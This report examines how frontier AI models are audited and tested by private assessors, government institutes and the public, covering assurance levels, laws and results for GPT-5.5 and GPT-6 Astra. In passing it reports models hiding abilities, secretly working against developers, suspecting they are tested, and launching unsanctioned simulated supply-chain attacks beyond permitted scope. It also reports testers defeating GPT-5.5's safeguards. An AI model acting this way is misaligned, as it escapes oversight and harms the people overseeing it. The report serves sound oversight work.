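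The list also covers more risks than most developers' own lists. The sycophantic GPT-4o update fell outside every area OpenAI tracked, but it would probably fit the list's fourth category. The plan isn't designed to cover slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

### The four assurance levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

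| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Remote use of several model versions, with filters on or off; chain of thought; some internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to internals; samples of training data and logs; safety cases; incident records; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | About $1 million or more |
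| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several separate teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

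After an AAL-1 audit, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Auditors at this level can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious conflicts between a company's policy and its documents, but not abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out or systems the company hasn't mentioned. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions wouldn't call such work an audit. They place METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples.

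At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, and look for signs that it is hiding its abilities. They also compare release records with the written policy and ask staff how decisions are really made. They could then report that the company had described its tests accurately and had followed its own rules for a particular release. Such an audit should expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results, though a company could still hide a whole training run. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 for all developers near the frontier and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026.

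OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four outside assessors come close to AAL-2 in some respects. Apollo Research will place a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and the researchers who worked on them. But Apollo will examine a narrow set of claims, about whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this is also less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

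Interviews are useful only if staff feel able to talk. CNBC (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an auditor.

At AAL-3, auditors can examine anything in the company and follow major decisions as they happen. They could confirm that the company had disclosed every training run above an agreed size. Someone other than the company has to pay them. A reader who thinks the company would take any chance to cheat would still need AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues compare to checking compliance with an arms control treaty. They suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

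### Why AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible

To give high assurance, auditors must show that the company has left out nothing important. That is hard when an employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick or switch off a safety feature in moments. Auditors would need to watch for such actions all the time and see the information that the company most wants to protect.

Brundage and colleagues propose several tools for this. Compute accounting tracks how a company uses its computing power, so a large hidden training run would show up as a gap in the records. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else about it. They also suggest paying employees who report hidden systems.

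The technical tools don't yet work at the scale of a leading AI company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small systems that no customers use. Google DeepMind has since run a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to its researchers, quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This stops a developer from training its model on the test, but doesn't tell the evaluator whether the developer has hidden another model. Brundage and colleagues guessed in January 2026 that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

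### Checking the developer's work or testing afresh

Developers also want outside assessors, but in a more limited role. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions for them: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means that outsiders check the developer's own assessment. They can rerun the developer's tests, which might show that a small change in a prompt alters the result. This requires a nearly identical model and the original prompts and scoring rules, and even then the results will vary somewhat because models don't always give the same answer. They can also review the design of the tests and ask, for instance, whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles. Or they can review the whole argument from the evidence to the conclusion that a model is safe. OpenAI sought confirmation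 when it asked outsiders to review its methods for gpt-oss.

In a robustness assessment, outsiders test a safety claim with their own methods. METR did this when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol with its own tasks and scoring. Attacking a model's safeguards is also a form of robustness assessment. In supplementation, outsiders provide the developer with extra staff or specialist knowledge, such as a biologist who designs a test. Supplementation has less to do with checking the developer's claims.

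An outsider who repeats a badly designed test will repeat its flaw. One who reviews the design may catch the flaw, but still works within the developer's framework. Fresh testing is therefore better evidence when the developer's approach is in doubt. Confirmation is better for finding out whether a company did what it reported, which separate tests can't establish. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold. But the developer usually judges how far away a model is, and the Forum also lets developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply those outsiders should look. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen their inquiry when they find something worrying.

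### Who the assessors are

METR is the best-known private assessor. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* put its staff at 20 in early 2024. By October 2026 it had fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC, but its funding had grown much faster. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in the whole of 2024. It has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

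The other leading nonprofits are more specialised. For example, Apollo Research focuses on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. Four assessors have agreements to work inside OpenAI: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. AVERI, which launched in January 2026, develops frameworks and standards for audits.

Commercial firms are entering the field too. Vals AI, which tests models on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, supplies embedded assessors to Anthropic, which pays for their work.

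In February 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute authorised the company Scale AI to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that developers could choose whether to share their results with the Institute. With this arrangement, the government could avoid the cost of building its own testing facilities. But Scale AI mainly sells training data for AI, so a developer it tested could also be a customer.

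### Laws and voluntary commitments

Most outside assessment has been voluntary, but legislators have begun to require it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies when developers must have independent assessments, according to Koivula and Tlaie. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. MINT Research reports that, from 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries.

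California is organising the supply of assessors through two laws. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The nonprofit Fathom proposed such organisations in 2025 as private bodies that the government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed both bills, OpenAI on the day Newsom signed them.

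A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also use these organisations. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. Fathom helped draft the language, and OpenAI has expressed support for the provision on verification organisations.

For now, the closest thing to a national rule is the White House Accord, a one-page document that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. NPR reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, and CNBC found that companies and assessors had not yet agreed on who will pay, how much access assessors will get and whom they will report to. The companies are free to settle these details as they like, even though the details will determine whether an assessment has any value.

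Two days before the signing, experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own oversight (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, 2026). The companies' support doesn't make private assessment a bad idea, since a careful company has its own reasons to want its rivals audited. But the wording of the rules matters more because the companies are helping to shape them.

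*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a more basic objection. It argues that evaluations are useful only if the law requires outside audits and requires companies to act on bad results. Without such laws, it claims, work on evaluations takes effort away from getting them passed. A commenter replied that some regulation does exist and that evaluators helped bring it about. The Illinois law strengthens that reply because it makes audits compulsory. But a duty to commission an audit and publish a summary doesn't by itself oblige a company to act on bad results, so that part of the objection still stands.

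### Too few assessors

Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the network of assessors is "not robust enough right now". METR has fewer than 50 staff to cover several companies that each employ thousands, and an AAL-2 audit would occupy some of METR's staff for months. If every large developer needs an audit in 2028, weak firms may step in to meet the demand. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, expects an influx of money into the field, but even with more funding, it takes time to train people who understand both bioweapons and language models.

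Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for parts of the work while remaining responsible for the whole, as happens in other industries. They also suggest that academics, including graduate students, could train as part-time auditors. Their accreditation plan would give individuals a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. People without it could still take part in limited roles. Governments could then insist on accredited organisations when they buy AI for hospitals or defence.

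Legal risk could also keep auditors away from the most dangerous systems. An auditor whose honest report drives down a developer's share price might face a lawsuit it can't afford. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as someone remains liable if the system causes harm.

Accreditation can't fix weaknesses in the tests. Anka Reuel of Stanford, one of the paper's co-authors, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She added that results vary more when moving from a single model to a system, and then to many agents working together. This is a problem for a plan in which auditors judge whole companies. Auditors could check some of the evidence more easily, such as whether the right person approved a release, but a company can keep good records about a model whose abilities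 nobody has measured well.

### Audits that become box-ticking

An audit checks a company against a standard, and AI has few demanding ones. Brundage and colleagues note that existing rules generally require developers to have a safety policy without requiring much of its contents. An auditor could then truthfully certify that a company had kept a weak promise. When SaferAI graded 12 such policies, even the best earned about a third of the marks. Readers might also take the certificate to mean more than it does, a long-standing problem in financial auditing, where the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud.

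Detailed rules can make things worse if companies learn to satisfy them without reducing the danger. Rules also take years to update, while AI changes within months. Brundage and colleagues would keep an audit's goals fixed and let its methods change. They also want auditors to attack systems creatively, as security testers do, and to record what would count as success before they see the results.

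They acknowledge that their answer creates a problem, because if auditors have wide freedom over methods, companies can look for an auditor whose methods suit them.

### Shopping for a lenient reviewer

In most audits in other industries, the company under review chooses and pays its reviewer. Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron's accounts while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud. Freedman warned CNBC that AI assessors who depend on developers for revenue might likewise start "rubber-stamping".

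Brundage and colleagues would require standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They would also stop auditors from depending heavily on one client. In other fields, the limit is often 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees from any single client. AI auditors may struggle to stay below that because there are so few frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit.

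They also want a strict separation between auditing and advice. METR would have some trouble meeting this standard, even though it takes no payment for risk assessments. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR helps AI companies develop their safety policies and reviews the risk reports that some of them publish. It may find it hard to criticize a policy that it helped to shape.

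Koivula and Tlaie propose paying assessors from a common fund instead of having each developer pay its own. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated in July 2025 at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and set requirements for them. It would also move assessors to another company after a fixed period so that they didn't grow too close to one developer. Even the lowest contribution would cover several AAL-2 audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate.

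Anthropic has accepted part of this argument. When it announced that it would pay Accenture directly, it said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. But a company that disliked its assessors could stop contributing to a voluntary fund. Assessors would also still need the developer's cooperation, because the fund wouldn't control access to the models.

### An overseer for the auditors

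After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the auditors of publicly traded companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit body for AI, with standards that the government would approve. It would accredit auditors and inspect their work, for example by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine auditors who broke the rules or withdraw their accreditation. As a nonprofit, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with the industry it oversees for experts.

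An overseer would help reduce box-ticking and shopping for lenient reviewers, because auditors would have something to lose if they approved poor work. But financial auditors have still struggled with conflicts of interest since the reforms that created the Board. The AI industry could also gain influence over the overseer. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside the AI and auditing industries a significant share of the seats on the overseer's board, and let several governments appoint and remove members.

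The overseer would need legal powers to enforce its decisions, and Brundage and colleagues expect the necessary laws to take time. They hope that customers, investors and insurers will press companies to hire credible auditors in the meantime. This pressure is weakest on a developer that sells nothing to outside customers, though it may be building systems that are just as dangerous.

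## The case for government testing

A private auditor sees only what a developer agrees to show it, unless a law entitles it to more. A government can pass that law, which is the main reason for it to test AI systems itself. Governments already test other products. For example, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. AI testing in the United States is very different because developers take part voluntarily, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story.

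Government authority matters because the people at risk from an AI system often have no dealings with its developer. Someone harmed by an AI-assisted attack on a hospital may never have used the system involved. Customers and investors can press a company for better audits, but this person can do so only through a government.

Governments also have sensitive information that private evaluators lack. To design a good test, an evaluator needs to know how an attack would work in practice and where attackers get stuck. The AI Security Institute says that working this out in detail often requires highly sensitive information about how someone could cause harm and who might try. State evaluators with security clearance can use this information, while others have to rely on public sources and their own experts.

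A government tester doesn't need the developer's money, so it can give a model a bad report without losing a client. It may still lose access to the model if it has no legal right to test it.

A public body can run the same tests on every company's models. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it put the model three to six months behind the leading ones. The US government's testing centre ran its own set of benchmarks and estimated the gap at about eight months, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). The two estimates may rest on different benchmarks, and a US agency isn't a neutral judge of Chinese technology, but readers can at least compare the developer's claim with an outside measurement. Private evaluators such as METR also compare models, but a government with a legal right of access could include companies that refuse to take part.

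### How a government test works

The UK founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, also originally called the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

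Government institutes get access to models through agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US institute access to new models before and after release, FedScoop reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The British and American institutes also agreed to work together, and in November 2024 they published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

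The developer then gives the institute a model to test, often in more than one version. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) says developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

The AI Security Institute has to fit its work between receiving a model and the planned launch, so it runs quick automated tests first and brings in experts only if the results are worrying or surprising. This saves time, but the institute doesn't yet know how often a quick test would miss a danger that a slower one would find.

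The institute chooses its tests by mapping out how an AI system could contribute to a particular harm. If it is worried about inexperienced attackers, it writes prompts as a beginner would, and could copy them from recorded sessions with real beginners. It tests several kinds of hacking because a model that is poor at one may be good at another. It compares the model's results with those of human experts, novices or other leading models.

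Next, the institute tells the developer what it found. If testers got around a safeguard, for example, the developer can try to fix it and ask them to test the safeguard again. NIST describes the resulting changes as "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides which findings to act on.

The last step is publication. The institute can publish its own report, or the developer can summarise the findings in a system card, but some findings never reach the public. The AI Security Institute has released Inspect, the software it uses to write and run its tests, so outsiders can examine some of its methods even when they can't see a particular result.

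### Testing by consent and testing by right

The British and American institutes test models with the developers' consent. No law in either country requires a developer to give them a model before release or to wait for their results.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 kept government testing voluntary. The order contains no licensing requirement, no mandatory safety tests and no government veto over a launch, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers who take part still decide when to release their models. The order added a classified layer of evaluation by national security agencies.

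According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), agencies had until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department, which already ran a voluntary testing programme through CAISI, helps with the benchmarks. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026).

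The European Union has a legal right to test general-purpose AI models, at least on paper. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for these models, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation, including records of the developer's own tests. If the documents don't show whether the developer has complied, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, which the Act defines broadly enough to include serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation.

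To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. It sets a deadline and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market.

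This is much more than CAISI or the AI Security Institute can do, but it isn't a licensing system, because a developer can release a model in Europe without waiting for the AI Office to test it. The Office needs one of the grounds above to evaluate a model, and it must first consult a board of member states' representatives. A British or American institute can test a model weeks before launch if the developer is willing, while the European power is better suited to investigating a model already on sale.

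It is unclear whether the AI Office has used Article 92 to obtain a model. The Act doesn't require the Office to announce when it opens an evaluation, and the Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. The threat of a formal demand could make developers more forthcoming in these talks, but without a public case outsiders can't tell how well the power works.

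Voluntary testing has a practical advantage over compulsory testing because a developer that wants a good test can explain which tools suit the model and fix access problems quickly, while one under legal orders might do the minimum. But a developer that volunteers can also cooperate less next time if it dislikes the results. The best arrangement would probably be to give the government a legal right to test that it rarely has to use.

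### What the institutes could and couldn't establish about GPT-5.5

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows the benefits and limits of voluntary testing. OpenAI gave both institutes a version of the model close to the one it planned to launch and another that refused fewer requests, then published summaries of their findings in the system card.

| Institute | Subject of the test | Finding |
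|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Technical help for biology experts in hypothetical national security scenarios | No sign of a broad increase over a version of GPT-5 trained to refuse very little |
| CAISI | Hacking challenges and finding software flaws | Better than earlier GPT models; experts who probed it by hand saw a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex |
| UK AI Security Institute | Expert-level hacking tasks, with five attempts at each | 90.5% (± 12.9), against 71.4% (± 19.8) for GPT-5.4 |
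| UK AI Security Institute | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which might take an expert 20 hours | Completed in 1 of 10 attempts; GPT-5.4 never completed it |
| UK AI Security Institute | An attack on a simulated industrial control system | Not completed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Safeguards against malicious hacking requests | A serious weakness; the institute couldn't verify the repair |

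The British institute judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on the narrower hacking tasks, though the model's lead was within the margin of error. CAISI's experts saw only a marginal gain, but they compared GPT-5.5 with a particular earlier model and used different methods. Someone who read only one of the two accounts might be alarmed or reassured, depending on which one.

The company network result was more worrying. The British institute thought that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended business network without human help once inside. However, the simulation had no active defences and left out many features of real networks, so it could have overstated the danger. The institute also capped the token budget, which probably lowered the score and could have led it to understate the danger.

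The institutes learned less about whether OpenAI's protections worked. British testers spent six hours developing the attack that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious request. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. But the version it sent back had a configuration problem, and the British institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

OpenAI had also run separate campaigns with outside red teamers, and it reported that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had found and verified. This evidence is useful, but it isn't the same as letting the British team try again, because blocking known attacks doesn't show how a system will respond to new ones.

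OpenAI made all the later decisions itself. It classified the model's hacking ability as High rather than Critical, largely because the model had not produced complete, working attacks on well-defended software in the company's own tests. Its Safety Advisory Group found that the cyber safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and OpenAI then released the model to the public. Neither government had the power to make OpenAI wait for the British institute to test the repair.

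Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5's safeguards were good enough. He pointed out that Anthropic had kept Mythos, a model with similar hacking abilities, from general release. He accepted that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe and that OpenAI's monitoring of users added some protection, but he objected to the company deciding for itself whether the safeguards were good enough.

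He is right that this failure came from a lack of authority more than a lack of expertise. The institute had found a weakness that OpenAI needed to fix, and it knew what it still had to check. A rule that developers can't release a model until the tester has checked any serious repair would have solved the problem, perhaps with a short delay, whereas a larger budget or better benchmarks would not have.

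### Later British tests

The AI Security Institute has since looked more closely at how models behave. It evaluated GPT-5.6's alignment and its monitorability, which is how easily an overseer can detect misconduct from what the model writes and does. OpenAI included both evaluations in its system card for the model.

The AI Security Institute published its own report on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026. In simulations, the institute recorded models making supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people rely on in order to reach them. Nobody had asked the models to attack these targets, which were outside the permitted scope. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports such attacks in 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

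The testers built the scenario themselves and had OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so the 29.2% figure doesn't measure how often customers would see such an attack. The comparison with Sol is more informative. A test of hacking skill alone could also miss this kind of result, because the result depends on whether the model attacked without permission. But OpenAI had been rolling Astra out for more than three weeks by the time the institute published the result.

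Government evaluators can have accidents too. The institute has published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its routine cyber tests. On 1 October it described recent security changes to its test systems and the work still to do. A state body that tests dangerous models needs the same precautions as a developer and outside scrutiny of its mistakes.

### Political control of the US institute

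CAISI lacked stable leadership in 2026. In April the Commerce Department was reportedly about to put Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, in charge, but reversed the decision as he was starting the job. It then chose Chris Fall, a former head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

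By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match Trump's preferred term for AI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the government had also asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press (AP) attributed this to two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

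Critics worry that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. In October President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff, to keep America ahead. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that he has also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". Officials at an institute close to the White House could find it awkward to announce that a leading American model is dangerous.

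A government that sees AI as a race also has a reason to publicise faults in foreign models and keep quiet about faults in domestic ones. CAISI's record doesn't show whether this has happened. It has published two critical evaluations of DeepSeek. The earlier one, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), faulted the company's models on performance, cost and security, and discussed their censorship. But CAISI's predecessor helped publish the evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model.

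Others think that a closer relationship with the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A public tester also can't, and shouldn't, escape politics entirely, since its authority comes from elected politicians. The British institute, for example, sits within a government department. The main danger is that politicians could change a result or stop its publication. A law could reduce that danger by giving the tester's director a fixed term and requiring the tester to publish its main findings. An informal relationship with the White House offers no such protection, and a later president could redirect the centre as easily as this one did.

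### Small budgets and narrow priorities

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. METR raised commitments worth roughly seven times that amount in six months. Even so, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

The size of the budget is a political choice, and the British example shows that a government can spend much more. But money won't solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test whether agents act safely in the real world. For instance, a tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

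The US government may also be unsure what it wants its testers to do. The companies behind the White House Accord have committed to hiring their outside auditors by the end of 2026, and said an independent committee should meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are complying, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies also hire their own evaluators. The government could test for the risks that require secret information to assess and check the private auditors' work on the rest, but the administration hasn't adopted such a plan.

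Officials concentrate on national security. CAISI's tests of GPT-5.5 covered biology and hacking, and the June executive order deals only with hacking. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that the security framing overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The British institute has a wider remit, which includes whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether it gives safe advice. But it says it favours subjects where the state has special expertise and where it won't duplicate others' work.

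This is a sensible way to divide the work as long as someone else tests for discrimination and invasions of privacy. Private evaluators could, but they tend to follow their funders' interests, and most of the best-known ones also concentrate on catastrophic risks. The EU defines systemic risk more broadly, which gives its AI Office a legal basis to examine some of the neglected harms if it chooses to.

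### Findings the public never sees

In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. CAISI had not resumed publishing them by November. The NSA's assessments under the executive order are classified, though the agency may share them with developers and researchers where appropriate.

Some secrecy is reasonable. Test details can help attackers, and evaluators who draw on intelligence have to protect their sources. The public doesn't need to read every result if the government can act on it. Under the AI Act, for example, the Commission could order a developer to fix a danger without publishing the details. American officials can't use a secret finding this way, because the June order gave them no power over releases. They can warn the developer privately, but if it releases the model anyway, the public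 may never learn of the warning.

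## The case for open public scrutiny

Specialists do the testing whether a developer, a private assessor or a government runs it, and many of them know each other. Beth Barnes left OpenAI to found METR, and the US government nearly put a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher in charge of CAISI. People who favour open scrutiny worry that even honest specialists who work on the same problems come to agree about which problems matter, and that no conflict-of-interest rule can fix this. A nurse or a benefits claimant might want to know about something else. Open scrutiny would let researchers, journalists, users and affected groups choose what to test and how, without asking the developer first.

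In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe how companies narrow the range of questions researchers study. They had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes, while applicants without contacts sometimes heard nothing back. Researchers who were unsure how a company would react also had a reason to choose milder subjects, such as a model's text instead of its images, which were more likely to cause offence. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who went ahead with their research, so it leaves out those who gave up.

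### Opening up and closing down

Much of the theory behind this position comes from Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex. Stirling (2008), in *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"*, separates the appraisal of a technology, in which people gather and weigh what they know about it, from the commitments that follow, such as investments, laws and product launches. Appraisal closes down a debate when it gives decision-makers a single recommended answer. It opens up a debate when it sets out several reasonable answers and explains which assumptions and values lead to each. Decision-makers then still have to choose, and they can't claim that the experts left them no choice.

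METR made its result for GPT-5.6 Sol slightly more open to scrutiny by publishing all three time horizons instead of only the standard one.

Stirling distinguishes three reasons for involving the public. The normative reason is that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them. The substantive reason is that they know things experts don't, so the decision will be better. The instrumental reason is that their involvement helps someone reach an existing goal, such as winning trust for a product.

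The instrumental reason is the problematic one, and it can corrupt expert analysis as easily as public participation. A company that has already decided to launch can commission a risk assessment or hold a public consultation, and may be able to use either to justify its decision. A process can therefore involve thousands of people and still close down debate if someone else has already fixed the question. Organisers of public assessments of genetically modified crops, for instance, tended to keep alternatives off the agenda and ask how to make the crops safe or acceptable. In an earlier chapter, *Opening up or closing down?*, Stirling argued that supporters of expert analysis and supporters of participation had both neglected this problem.

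### What a test stands for

A test happens in one setting, and people use its result to predict what will happen in another. The sociologist Trevor Pinch argued in 1993 that this prediction depends on judging the two settings to be similar in the ways that matter. The result can't establish that similarity by itself, since any two situations are alike in some ways and different in others. If people stop accepting the similarity, they will stop trusting the prediction, even if the test was run well.

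*Put to the Test* (Marres and Stark, 2020) discusses sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of American nuclear missiles. The United States tested the missiles by firing them from California to the Marshall Islands, rather than toward the targets they would have had in a war. MacKenzie concluded that logic and reality were not enough to explain why people accept most test results as fact, and that agreement among accredited specialists was also needed.

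The simulated company network that GPT-5.5 attacked in the UK AI Security Institute's test had no active defences. A hospital's IT staff may be better able than an AI researcher to judge how closely it resembles the network they run. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 often suspected it was being tested, which is another reason to doubt the resemblance.

Marres and Stark want sociologists to judge a test by its consequences as well as its result. Their example is the fallout from nuclear testing. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission studied how many bombs countries could explode before the fallout reached a "doomsday level". Health officials wanted to know how much radioactive strontium-90 was getting into people's bodies, but bone samples were hard to obtain. In December 1958 a group of citizens and scientists in St. Louis asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth. The group collected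 almost 15,000 teeth in the first year and more than 300,000 by 1970. Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, reported in 1961 that strontium-90 levels were four times as high in the teeth of children born in 1954 as in those of children born in 1951. President Kennedy phoned her to acknowledge the survey's part in the 1963 treaty that limited nuclear tests.

The Commission had far more money and equipment, but the parents were asking about their own children and had the children's teeth to test. They also had scientists to help them and official figures on contaminated milk to start from. Few groups that worry about an AI system have this much to work with.

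### From "should it be deployed?" to "did it pass?"

A company deciding whether to release a model that is good at hacking could ask who would benefit, who would suffer if things went wrong, whether those people had accepted the risk, and whether a more limited release would be enough. A threshold test replaces these questions with whether the model passed or, if it didn't, whether the safeguards are good enough. In Stirling's terms, this closes down the debate, even if the test is perfect. By Pinch's argument, a pass is also only as good as the test's resemblance to real use, which the developer normally judges too.

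Fixed thresholds do have an advantage, though. A company that has promised to stop at a certain score will find it harder to justify continuing, while an open discussion of costs and benefits leaves plenty of room for excuses. Thresholds probably work best as a minimum requirement. The company would hold back any model that failed, and people would still have to decide whether to release one that passed.

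### Tests that need no permission

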